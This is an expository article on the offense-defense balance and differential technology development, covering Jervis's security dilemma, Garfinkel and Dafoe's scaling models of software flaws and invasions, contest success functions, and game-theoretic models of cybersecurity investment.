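# Offense-defense balance in models of differential technology development

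## What does it mean to say that a technology favors attack or defense?

The offense-defense balance is how much a unit of effort put into attack achieves against a unit put into defense. A contest is defense-dominant when the defender gets more from equal effort, and offense-dominant when the attacker does. A fortified wall favors defense because a small garrison behind it can hold off a much larger army, so an attacker has to put in several times the defender's effort. A pathogen that passes easily from person to person favors offense. The attacker may need only one successful release, after which the disease spreads with no further effort, while the defender has to find it, treat it and interrupt its transmission everywhere it goes.

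Political scientists developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain wars between states. Researchers who study catastrophic risk adopted it later because most of the dangers that concern them come from things people make. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, said that natural events such as asteroid strikes caused past extinctions, while humans have created today's most significant risks. He named nuclear weapons and climate change, and said advanced AI and synthetic biology may be next. If he is right, the danger people face depends partly on which technologies they develop and in what order.

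### Origins in the study of war

The political scientists George Quester and Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in the late 1970s, Quester in the book *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) and Jervis in the article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis asked why states that would all accept the existing borders still arm against each other and sometimes fight.

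Part of the answer lies in the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone except burglars, but states have fewer options of that kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British leaders saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that the fleet was directed against Britain, but thought British leaders overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

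The offense-defense balance partly determines how severe the dilemma becomes. Jervis separated two questions about the balance. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

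The answer about spending mainly affects arms races. Suppose a state can restore its security by spending 50 cents on new forces for every dollar its rival spends. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, so total spending approaches $200 million. If restoring security instead takes two dollars for every dollar the rival spends, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million, $800 million and so on, and neither side can safely stop. Jervis added that the first outcome requires leaders to have reasonable ideas about how much security they need.

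Whether a technology rewards striking first matters most in a crisis. A government with unprotected missiles may lose them on the ground if it waits, so it has a reason to fire early, and its rival has a reason to strike even earlier. Missiles in hardened silos create much less pressure to strike first.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write that most later writers kept only the question about spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe do the same, following a suggestion by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann that first-strike advantage should be a separate concept. In this narrower sense, the balance describes the return on effort and leaves out the benefit of moving first. Quantifying it also requires deciding what counts as effort and what counts as success.

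### How the balance leads to harm

A shift in the balance can do harm by changing whether an attack succeeds and also whether anyone chooses to attack.

The effect on success is nearly true by definition, because if effort spent on attack goes further, attackers achieve more at the same levels of effort. The effect on choice needs more argument. Jervis reasoned that when leaders expect the offense to win, they also expect wars to be short, cheap and decisive, so victory looks profitable. Governments have to arm heavily in advance, since a war could end before their factories deliver anything, and they have to recruit allies in peacetime. They also become quicker to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of hostility. When the defense has the advantage, a state that fears attack does better to prepare its defenses, and several states can do this at once without threatening each other.

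Leaders act on the offense-defense balance they perceive, which can differ from the actual one. In 1914 governments on both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a decisive lead. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if leaders had foreseen this, war might still have broken out, but without the same pressure to strike first.

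Jervis (1978) took it as generally agreed that no defense could stop a nuclear attack. He still treated the effect of nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for the defense, because the victim's surviving weapons would destroy the attacker in turn. Partly because neither side can block an attack, each makes sure it can retaliate, so neither has a reason to strike first. This kind of safety requires an attacker who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify. A small group that releases a pathogen anonymously may meet neither condition.

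Scholars disagree about whether an advantage for the offense makes actors more likely to choose to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 1997 draft by James Fearon, who argued that offense-dominance on land might make the outcomes of wars more variable and so lead cautious leaders to hold back. They also cite Erik Gartzke's argument that an advantage for the offense in cyberspace can support defense in the physical world, but they do not take a side. The disagreement matters less when the likely attackers are people already set on causing harm, so the claim that a technology is dangerous because it favors attack is stronger for them than for governments deciding whether to go to war.

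### Why a device has no balance of its own

Whether a technology is "offensive" or "defensive" depends on more than the object itself, although people commonly use the terms as if they described a property of the object, like its weight. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga told delegates to the disarmament conferences of the 1920s and 1930s that a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at." The delegates spent much of their time trying to sort weapons into these two categories, and mostly failed.

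Jervis collected cases that support Madariaga. Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a properly concentrated French tank reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield, though such weapons seem purely defensive because they can only be used once enemy planes arrive. Fortifications can also help an aggressor. By Winston Churchill's account, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter German territory and would change their foreign policies accordingly.

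For this reason Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance where others speak of "the" balance. Each of these can reverse the verdict on a technology:

- **The objective.** Trenches made it hard for Germany to take more of France in the First World War. They also made it hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out of the land they had already taken.
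- **The actors.** An army that threatens a neighbor across an open plain is a much smaller threat to an island. A balance between two particular countries, such as England and France, can therefore differ from the typical balance across a whole system of states.
- **The form of conflict.** In a conventional war, shielding a city is defense. Between two nuclear powers that deter each other by threatening retaliation, Jervis classed city defenses as predominantly offensive, because a state that could protect its population could attack with less to fear.

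The distinction between offense and defense still has meaning. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to the skeptics at the conferences that some cases are clear even if the line is blurred. Jervis suggested asking whether each side would need a weapon if the other had none, a comparison that often works when absolute labels fail. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, but Germany would have needed them to break through the French lines even if France had none. Tanks therefore mattered more to the attacker there, although both armies could use them.

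Tanks and anti-aircraft missiles are dual-use technologies, meaning they serve both harmful and protective purposes. The term leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. This balance matters more when every useful tool also helps attackers, because safety then depends on how much each side gains. If purely protective tools exist, people can buy those without threatening anyone, even if the tools are not especially cheap.

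### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Models of catastrophe usually express danger using the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has yet occurred, and cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. The offense-defense balance enters these models through the hazard rate, because the hazard from deliberate attack depends on how often people attempt attacks and how often those attempts succeed.

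To get from one quantity to the other, modelers add up the hazard over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models the risk of humans losing control of AI, calls the total the cumulative hazard, $H$. The chance of surviving the whole period is $e^{-H}$, so the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

The baseline of a related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), assigns a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to a period of very rapid AI progress, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard $H$ of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The 75 percent is an input, so it is not evidence about the real chance. Halving the hazard at every moment lowers $H$ to 0.69 and the probability to 50 percent. Halving it again lowers the probability to about 29 percent. When risk is high, a defense that halves the hazard removes much less than half of the risk.

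Over long periods, whether the hazard rises or falls matters more than its starting level. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives a cumulative risk of about 63 percent over a century and close to 100 percent over a thousand years. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year but halves every ten years, the cumulative risk over all future time is only about 13 percent. A technology can therefore raise the hazard for a while and still lower cumulative risk, if it makes the hazard fall sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, stopping progress is no longer perfectly safe, because the existing hazard continues.

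### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Imperfect enforcement may be tolerable for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few violations do limited damage, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after a single breach. Bostrom thought people can instead influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

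In 2002, Bostrom defined "differential technological development" as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards other technologies create. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons and their delivery systems. Some accounts, including Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, date the phrase to Bostrom's 2014 work, but the 2002 paper already contains both the term and the definition. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), emphasized changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk, and included safer substitutes as well as defenses.

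Sandberg uses a historical example to show why the order in which technologies are developed matters. He argues that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

Suppose that a new means of attack creates a hazard of 1 percent a year, and that a working defense removes the hazard completely once people deploy it. If the time between the two, the defense lag, is 20 years, the cumulative risk is about 18 percent. Deploying the defense ten years sooner, or delaying the means of attack by ten years, cuts the risk to just under 10 percent. Bringing both forward by ten years changes neither the lag nor the risk.

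Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in words: developments that advance offense and defense equally are neutral for security, except when they come from responsible countries, which would gain a greater lead over potential enemies. Much research advances both, and its effect on risk depends on whether it advances them equally. A funder who speeds up a dual-use field needs to estimate which side will gain more, for which attackers and which kind of attack, and how soon defenders will be able to use the results. Proposals to favor defensive technologies, including the defensive accelerationism of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, depend on someone being able to estimate this before the technology exists.

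## How is the balance measured, and does it change with spending?

Bostrom holds that a technology is neutral for security when it advances offense and defense equally. This assumes that the balance depends only on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so that doubling both changes nothing. If the amounts also matter, a technology that helps both sides equally can still make attacks easier or harder. Telling which is true requires a measure of the balance.

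### Cost ratios

The most common measure is a ratio of costs. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacking state needs to win. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and a higher number means defense is easier. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divided the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

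Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that these definitions, though almost identical, differ on whether the ratio can change with spending. In Lynn-Jones's version, the same ratio holds at every level of spending, so if $3 million is just enough against $1 million, $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann start from the forces that a particular defender has deployed, so their ratio could be 3:1 against a small army and 5:1 against a large one, although Glaser and Kaufmann did not point this out.

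Both definitions also assume that an attacker always wins above the required force ratio and always loses below it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios* covers 672 division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991, and in these some outnumbered attackers won while others lost. Attackers with at least half the defender's strength, but less than all of it, won 42 percent of their 77 battles. Those with between a quarter and a half won 22 percent, but of only nine battles. Outnumbered commanders probably attack mainly when they have some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops, so these percentages overstate the chances of a typical outnumbered force. Even so, a fixed threshold based on numbers alone does not easily explain them.

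In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) later allowed for chance by imagining yearly exercises at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to spend on any existing conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander would get an increasing budget until the attack succeeded in, say, 70 or 90 percent of the trials. That final budget would give the balance for the year, and a change from one year to the next would reflect new technology. Lynn-Jones compared the result to a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy but still reveals a trend. In a footnote, Lynn-Jones suggested running the exercise with both brigades and divisions to see whether the balance varies with force size.

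Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, preferred a much broader measure that combined technology with military doctrine, geography, alliances and several other factors. As Lynn-Jones recounts, critics doubted that other scholars could reproduce Van Evera's estimates, and Richard Betts objected that the measure confused the balance with relative power. A cost ratio omits much of what decides wars, but two people who calculate it separately have some chance of getting the same number.

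### Contest success functions

A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from the effort of both sides. Economists use these functions to study tournaments, lobbying and armed conflict. A simple one is

$$p = \frac{A}{A + \theta D},$$

where $p$ is the attacker's chance of winning, $A$ is the attacker's effort, $D$ is the defender's effort, and $\theta$ is the balance parameter, which fixes how much defensive effort offsets a unit of attack. When $\theta$ is above 1 the contest is defense-dominant, and when it is below 1 the contest is offense-dominant.

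When $\theta = 3$, an attacker who spends as much as the defender wins 25 percent of the time and must spend three times as much to get even odds. The parameter describes the return on spending but doesn't determine how much each side spends, so the defender can still be likely to lose a defense-dominant contest. At $\theta = 3$, an attacker who outspends the defender ten to one wins about 77 percent of the time.

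*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which two sides divide limited resources among several battlefields, presents the version with $\theta = 1$ and describes it as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where results tend to change gradually with spending. In this formula, each extra unit of attack raises the chance of success by less than the one before. At $\theta = 3$, the attacker needs three times the defender's spending for a 50 percent chance, nine times for 75 percent and 27 times for 90 percent, and no amount makes success certain. Lynn-Jones's exercise would therefore give a balance of 7:1 in this contest with a threshold of 70 percent and 27:1 with a threshold of 90 percent, so a cost ratio means little unless the chance of success is also stated.

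A more general version has a second parameter, $r$, for how sharply the outcome depends on relative effort:

$$p = \frac{A^r}{A^r + (\theta D)^r}.$$

At $\theta = 3$, an attacker still has to spend three times as much as the defender for even odds, whatever the value of $r$. With $r = 1$, an attacker who spends twice as much as the defender wins 40 percent of the time, and one who spends four times as much wins 57 percent. With $r = 10$, those chances become about 2 percent and 95 percent. As $r$ increases further, the formula approaches Lynn-Jones's original definition, in which the attacker wins whenever $A$ exceeds $\theta D$ and loses otherwise.

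In both formulas, doubling $A$ and $D$ together leaves $p$ unchanged because the factor of two cancels. This follows from an assumption the modeler makes at the start. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived two common families of functions from axioms. In one, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the efforts, and in the other it depends on their difference. According to *New contest success functions* (2014), the ratio family rests on the axiom that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances (scale invariance), while the difference family rests on the axiom that adding the same amount to everyone's effort has no effect on them (translation invariance).

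These axioms lead to different predictions about growth. Take the difference form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(D-A)/10}}.$$

In the difference form, an attacker who spends 10 against a defender's 20 wins 27 percent of the time. If both double their spending, the gap grows from 10 to 20 and the attacker's chance falls to 12 percent. The chance would stay the same in the ratio form. The choice of formula therefore at least partly determines whether growth on both sides helps the attacker, even when the modeler chose it only for convenience. A modeler can instead derive the function from how a particular kind of attack works.

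### Measures that vary with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as $E[S] = F(A, D)$, where $F$ can be any function of the attacker's effort $A$ and the defender's effort $D$. Success can be a probability, an area of captured territory, or a number of stolen passwords. Two rivals may need separate functions, one for each direction of attack.

Effort can also be measured in money, military capability or the welfare that each side gives up. Money is easy to count, but lost welfare is often closer to what strategists care about. The choice of unit affects how people describe technical progress. For example, if a tool for finding software flaws becomes ten times as productive at the same price, effort in dollars stays constant while effort in capability grows tenfold.

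Garfinkel and Dafoe then define two measures. The ratio-for-success asks how the defender's spending compares with the least that an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success, $S^*$:

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}.$$

A larger value means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. The success-from-a-ratio asks how well the attacker does when the defender spends $R^*$ times as much as the attacker:

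$$F_{R^*}(D) = F\left(\frac{D}{R^*}, D\right).$$

It generalizes another of Van Evera's suggestions, which was to ask how likely an aggressor would be to conquer a state with comparable resources.

Both measures are functions of $D$, the amount the defender spends. In the ratio form with $\theta = 3$, the ratio-for-success for even odds is one third and the success from equal spending is 25 percent, whatever the value of $D$. With other functions, the measures can rise or fall as $D$ grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise offensive scaling and a fall defensive scaling. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, growth in both sides' effort first helps the attacker and later the defender.

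A border wall shows how the amount of spending can matter. If a wall covers half the border, an attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides. Nobody can check this, since France might have spent the extra money on something else.

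### The software-flaw model

A zero day is a software flaw that an intruder can exploit and that the software's developers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows. Defenders search for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them, so it is not obvious who gains when both search harder.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender's systems contain $N$ flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The attacker finds $\min(N, A)$ of them. Because the two sides search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any one of these is $(N - \min(N,D))/N$. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero days that the attacker can expect to acquire:

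$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \cdot \frac{N - \min(N,D)}{N}.$$

The table shows this for a system with ten flaws. The last column gives the effort the attacker would need to expect one zero day, with the defender's effort fixed at the level in the first column.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days | Attacker's effort for one zero day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
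| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | impossible |

When both sides spend little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As they spend more, the attacker finds flaws faster than the defender can cancel them, up to an effort of 5. After that, the defender has found so many flaws that few remain for the attacker to exploit. The cost ratio also changes with spending, even though the technology stays the same. For a threshold of one zero day, Lynn-Jones's balance is 1.1:1 when the defender spends 1, 0.4:1 when the defender spends 5, and 1.1:1 again when the defender spends 9.

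The reason is clearer when only one side adds a unit of effort. When both sides spend 1, another unit of attack adds 0.9 zero days, while another unit of defense removes only 0.1, because the defender will probably fix a flaw that the attacker had not found. When both spend 5, each effect is 0.5. When both spend 9, another unit of attack adds 0.1 and another unit of defense removes 0.9. More defense always helps the defender in this model, but attackers gain at low levels because their own effort is growing too. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models AI investment in cybersecurity, calls the ratio between these effects the arms race ratio. It also varies there with what both sides invest, though in models of strategic response each side also adjusts its spending to the other's.

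The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defensive searching barely reduces the supply of zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when effort is small compared with the number of flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to keep 9.9 of them. Rescorla's conclusion no longer holds once defenders can find a large share of the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organizations that lag in computer security, attributes this pattern to the finite number of flaws in a fixed system and to the attacker's ability to use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them.

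### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool and find flaws in the same order, so an attacker who spends no more than the defender never gets a zero day. If attackers can work out where defenders have not looked, all five flaws they find at an effort of 5 could be usable, compared with 2.5 in the original model. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized automated tools may produce more correlated discoveries than people do. They call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous because this would work against the advantage attackers get from growth at low levels of effort.

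Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the period. In practice, developers keep writing code. If they add flaws as quickly as defenders find them, defenders can spend more every year without ever finding most of the flaws. The prediction that defense will win in the long run therefore requires tools that find a large majority of the flaws and find new ones faster than developers add them. The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, although somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it.

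Another assumption is that flaws do not get harder to find as they become scarce. Suppose each small increase in effort instead finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, with the first unit of effort still finding about one. The number of zero days still rises and then falls, but it peaks at an effort of about 7. At an effort of 10, where the original model gives zero, the attacker can expect 2.3 zero days. The expected number falls to 1.2 at an effort of 20 and about 0.5 at 30. Diminishing returns leave the basic pattern in place, as Garfinkel and Dafoe say, but the defender's advantage arrives much more slowly and is never complete.

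How success is measured matters even more when one breach can do most of the damage. Suppose each side finds $k$ of the ten flaws at random, and the attacker needs only one zero day. The attacker's chance of getting at least one is 90 percent at $k = 1$, more than 99 percent at $k = 5$ and 90 percent at $k = 9$. It reaches zero only at $k = 10$, when the defender finds every flaw. Between $k = 5$ and $k = 9$, the average number of zero days falls by almost two thirds, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one falls by less than 10 percentage points.

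Many systems do not fail from a single flaw. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries that favor each side in computer security. For example, attackers need only one success, which favors them, but they must penetrate all defenses, which favors defenders. The first can be true of a network with many separate entrances, and the second of a network with several layers of defense behind each entrance. Layers help the defender most when no single flaw opens all of them.

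### The invasion model

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a land war. The idea goes back to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front. With fewer, the line has weak points where an attacker can concentrate and break through. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed model, with several dozen parameters. It also predicts that as the forces on both sides grow, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

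In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simpler version, success is the size of the force that gets through the line. The model has three parameters:

- $N$ is the number of points along the front where the attacker might strike.
- $B$ is the local advantage in numbers that the attacker needs to break through. A common rule of thumb sets it at 3 to 1, because troops who advance are more exposed than troops behind cover.
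- $M$ is the largest force that either side can usefully put at one point. Beyond it, soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way and make an easier target for artillery.

The defender does not know where the attack will come and so spreads its forces evenly, with $D/N$ at each point. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the maximum, $M$. At each point it attacks, it loses $B$ times the number of defenders there, and whatever is left gets through. Adding up the points gives

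$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ \max\{0, \min\{M, A - M(i-1)\}\} - B \min\left\{M, \frac{D}{N}\right\}\right).$$

The inner part of the formula is the number of attackers at point $i$. It equals $M$ until the attacker runs out of troops.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points, a breakthrough ratio of 2 and forces measured so that $M = 1$. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker puts its whole unit at one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes at two points and gets 0.6 through at each, for a total of 1.2. With three units each, the total is also 1.2, with four it is 0.8, and with five it is zero.

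With five units, the defender has half a unit at each point. An attacker needs twice that to cancel it, which is the most that fits at one point. Beyond this level, the defender can stop an attacker of any size because no more attackers fit, so there is no longer a cost ratio for breaking through. If the breakthrough ratio were 3, the defender would need only a third of the maximum density to reach this level. This result depends heavily on the limit $M$ on troops at each point and on treating the fight as a single round. Over several rounds, an attacker could replace fallen troops at the same point, and the defender could move reserves there. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold under such changes but say they have not studied multiple rounds in depth.

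They use the Normandy landings of 1944 as an illustration. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced Germany to spread its troops over many plausible sites. The Allies also came close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate, and Sword Beach in particular was congested. Germany could have held every plausible site more easily if both sides had had far larger forces, while with far smaller ones the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland. The case shows the mechanism in a real operation but cannot test the prediction, since the landings happened only once and at one level of force.

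### Gap exploitation and defensive saturation

Software flaws and invasions both involve an attack surface, the set of points where a defender can be attacked, and each side uses its effort to cover some of those points. At low levels of effort, the attacker can reach points that the defender has covered thinly or not at all, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. At high levels, the defender covers every point as fully as possible, which they call defensive saturation.

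These two conditions produce offensive-then-defensive scaling if two others also hold. First, fully covering a point must stop an attack there, as fixing a flaw does. Second, the results at individual points must determine the overall result, so that the attacker achieves almost nothing if every local attack fails and something significant if one succeeds. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the four conditions together are sufficient, though the pattern could also arise in other ways.

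The conditions help to identify contests in which growth never turns in the defender's favor. Consider a warship that defends itself against missiles by firing interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability $P$, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability $Q$. If the attacker fires $A$ missiles and the defender fires $D$ interceptors, the expected number of hits is

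$$E[S] = Q \cdot A \cdot (1-P)^{D/A}.$$

Suppose $P$ is 80 percent, $Q$ is 50 percent and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting past them. Ten missiles produce an average of 0.2 hits, and 100 missiles produce an average of 2, even though the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors. At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, the average number of hits is proportional to the number of missiles.

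The defender can compensate by using more interceptors per missile. To keep expected hits at or below 0.2 against 100 missiles, it would need four interceptors per missile, or 400 in total, compared with 20 against ten missiles. The defender therefore needs twenty times as many interceptors to offset a tenfold increase in missiles.

Saturation would require enough interceptors to block every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because interceptors would interfere with and accidentally destroy each other. A ship can also carry only a limited number. They therefore expect growth in missile numbers to favor the attacker at all levels.

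Unlike interceptors, drones defending against a drone swarm can hover in one place, coordinate their movements closely and engage several attackers one after another. This makes it more plausible that a defender could fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call eventual defensive scaling plausible but far from certain in this case, and their argument applies only if drones are the main defense against other drones. If defenders rely mainly on guns, the number of defensive drones matters less.

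They left attacks with pathogens, phishing and terrorism for later work. For pathogens, the condition that full coverage of a point stops the attack may be the hardest to meet, since it would require a defense that works against new diseases.

### How technology changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can affect these contests. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change the function that links effort to success, as machine guns and barbed wire did for land war. It can also increase the effort both sides put in while the function stays the same, either because economic growth gives them more to spend or because their tools become more productive.

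Earlier writers on the balance paid little attention to growth in effort. This was reasonable as long as they mainly studied armies, because a new invention seldom multiplies the number of soldiers. Software is different because extra copies cost very little, and some analysts expect the same of drones.

When growth in effort matters, Bostrom's rule about neutral technologies holds only in special cases, such as the ratio form. Suppose a new tool makes attackers and defenders five times as good at finding flaws in the ten-flaw system. If each side previously had an effort of 1, the expected number of zero days rises from 0.9 to 2.5. If each had an effort of 2, it falls from 1.6 to zero. To predict which will happen, a funder would need to know what share of the flaws defenders already find. Recent evidence on AI and computer security helps to answer that question. Both results also assume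 that defenders use the tool. If only attackers adopt it, the expected number of zero days rises to 4.5 in the first case and 8 in the second.

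## What happens to the balance when attackers and defenders respond to each other?

The calculations for the ten-flaw system set each side's effort by hand. In practice, an attacker who finds a target harder to break into can try harder, switch methods or give up, and a defender who expects this will choose a different level of protection. Once a model includes these choices, the balance is partly an input and partly a result. The modeler still supplies a contest success function, but the value of another unit of defense depends on how much effort each side chooses.

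### A threat that does not respond

The standard benchmark is Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model of how much an organization should spend on protecting its information. The organization minimizes the sum of its spending and its expected loss. The model leaves out the attacker's choices by assuming that the threat stays the same whatever the organization does.

Suppose a breach would cost $10 million and has a 75 percent chance of happening. Spending $z$ million on security cuts that chance to $0.75/(1+z)$. The best choice is to spend $1.74 million, because further spending would cost more than it saves. At that level, the chance of a breach is 27 percent.

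Gordon and Loeb proved, for two families of formulas, that the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without new spending. In the example, that limit is about $2.8 million. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that later work extended the rule to every case in which each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The rule can fail in other cases, and *SECAdvisor* (2023) mentions a counterexample. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that the best amount can also be zero when a system is very secure or very vulnerable. A very secure system gains little from more protection, and with some formulas a very vulnerable one improves too slowly to justify the cost.

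### An attacker who chooses how often to try

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker to this benchmark. The defender commits to a level of protection, then the attacker observes it and decides how many attempts to make. Economists call this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Ebel and Mitra adapted the attacker's side from a Cold War model of weapons deployment made at the RAND Corporation in about 1951.

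In the table, each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and a successful breach earns $10 million. The defender's figures are the same as before, except that 75 percent is now the initial chance that a single attempt succeeds. The number of attempts represents total effort, so it can be a fraction.

| Defender's spending ($ million) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a breach | Defender's spending plus expected loss ($ million) |
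|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

A defender who spends the benchmark amount of $1.74 million expects a 27 percent chance of a breach, but the actual chance is 69 percent because the attacker tries almost twice as often as it would against an unimproved system. Beyond $2.15 million, more spending discourages the attacker, and at $6.88 million even the first attempt is not worth its cost to the attacker. Ebel and Mitra call this level the price of deterrence. In this example, it is also the defender's cheapest option, even though it is about four times the benchmark amount.

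Deterrence is not always the best choice. Depending on the stakes and the system's initial vulnerability, the defender may do better to buy some protection and accept some attacks, or to buy none. A small change in initial vulnerability can change the best choice abruptly. The result also depends on the attacker weighing costs against gains, so it gives little reassurance about people who would attack whatever the cost.

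### Attacks that wear down defenses

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker decides how often to try but can't make the defender's existing protection less effective. In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono allows this. The attacker invests an amount $a$ in AI and the defender an amount $d$, and the chance of a breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0\,h(a)}{q_0\,h(a) + (1-q_0)\,(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s)}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, and $s$ measures how much useful evidence of attacks the defender's systems collect. The attacker's investment works through two channels:

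- **Stronger attacks.** The function $h(a)$ starts at 1 and rises with the attacker's investment, whatever the defender has done.
- **Eroded defenses.** The function $\delta(a)$ is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive investment. It starts at $\delta_0$ and falls as the attacker invests.

Bono includes the second channel because attackers direct their investment at whatever defenses they meet. If a defender is good at detecting intrusions, attackers work on evasion, and if it is good at sorting alerts, they flood it with alerts. Erosion has no effect on a defender that has invested nothing. The balance parameter was fixed in the simpler formulas, but here the attacker can lower the corresponding quantity by spending.

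The arms race ratio, $R$, divides the increase in breach risk from a little more attack by the decrease from a little more defense:

$$R = \frac{h'(a)\,(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s)}{h(a)\,\delta(a)\,s} + \frac{|\delta'(a)|\,d}{\delta(a)}.$$

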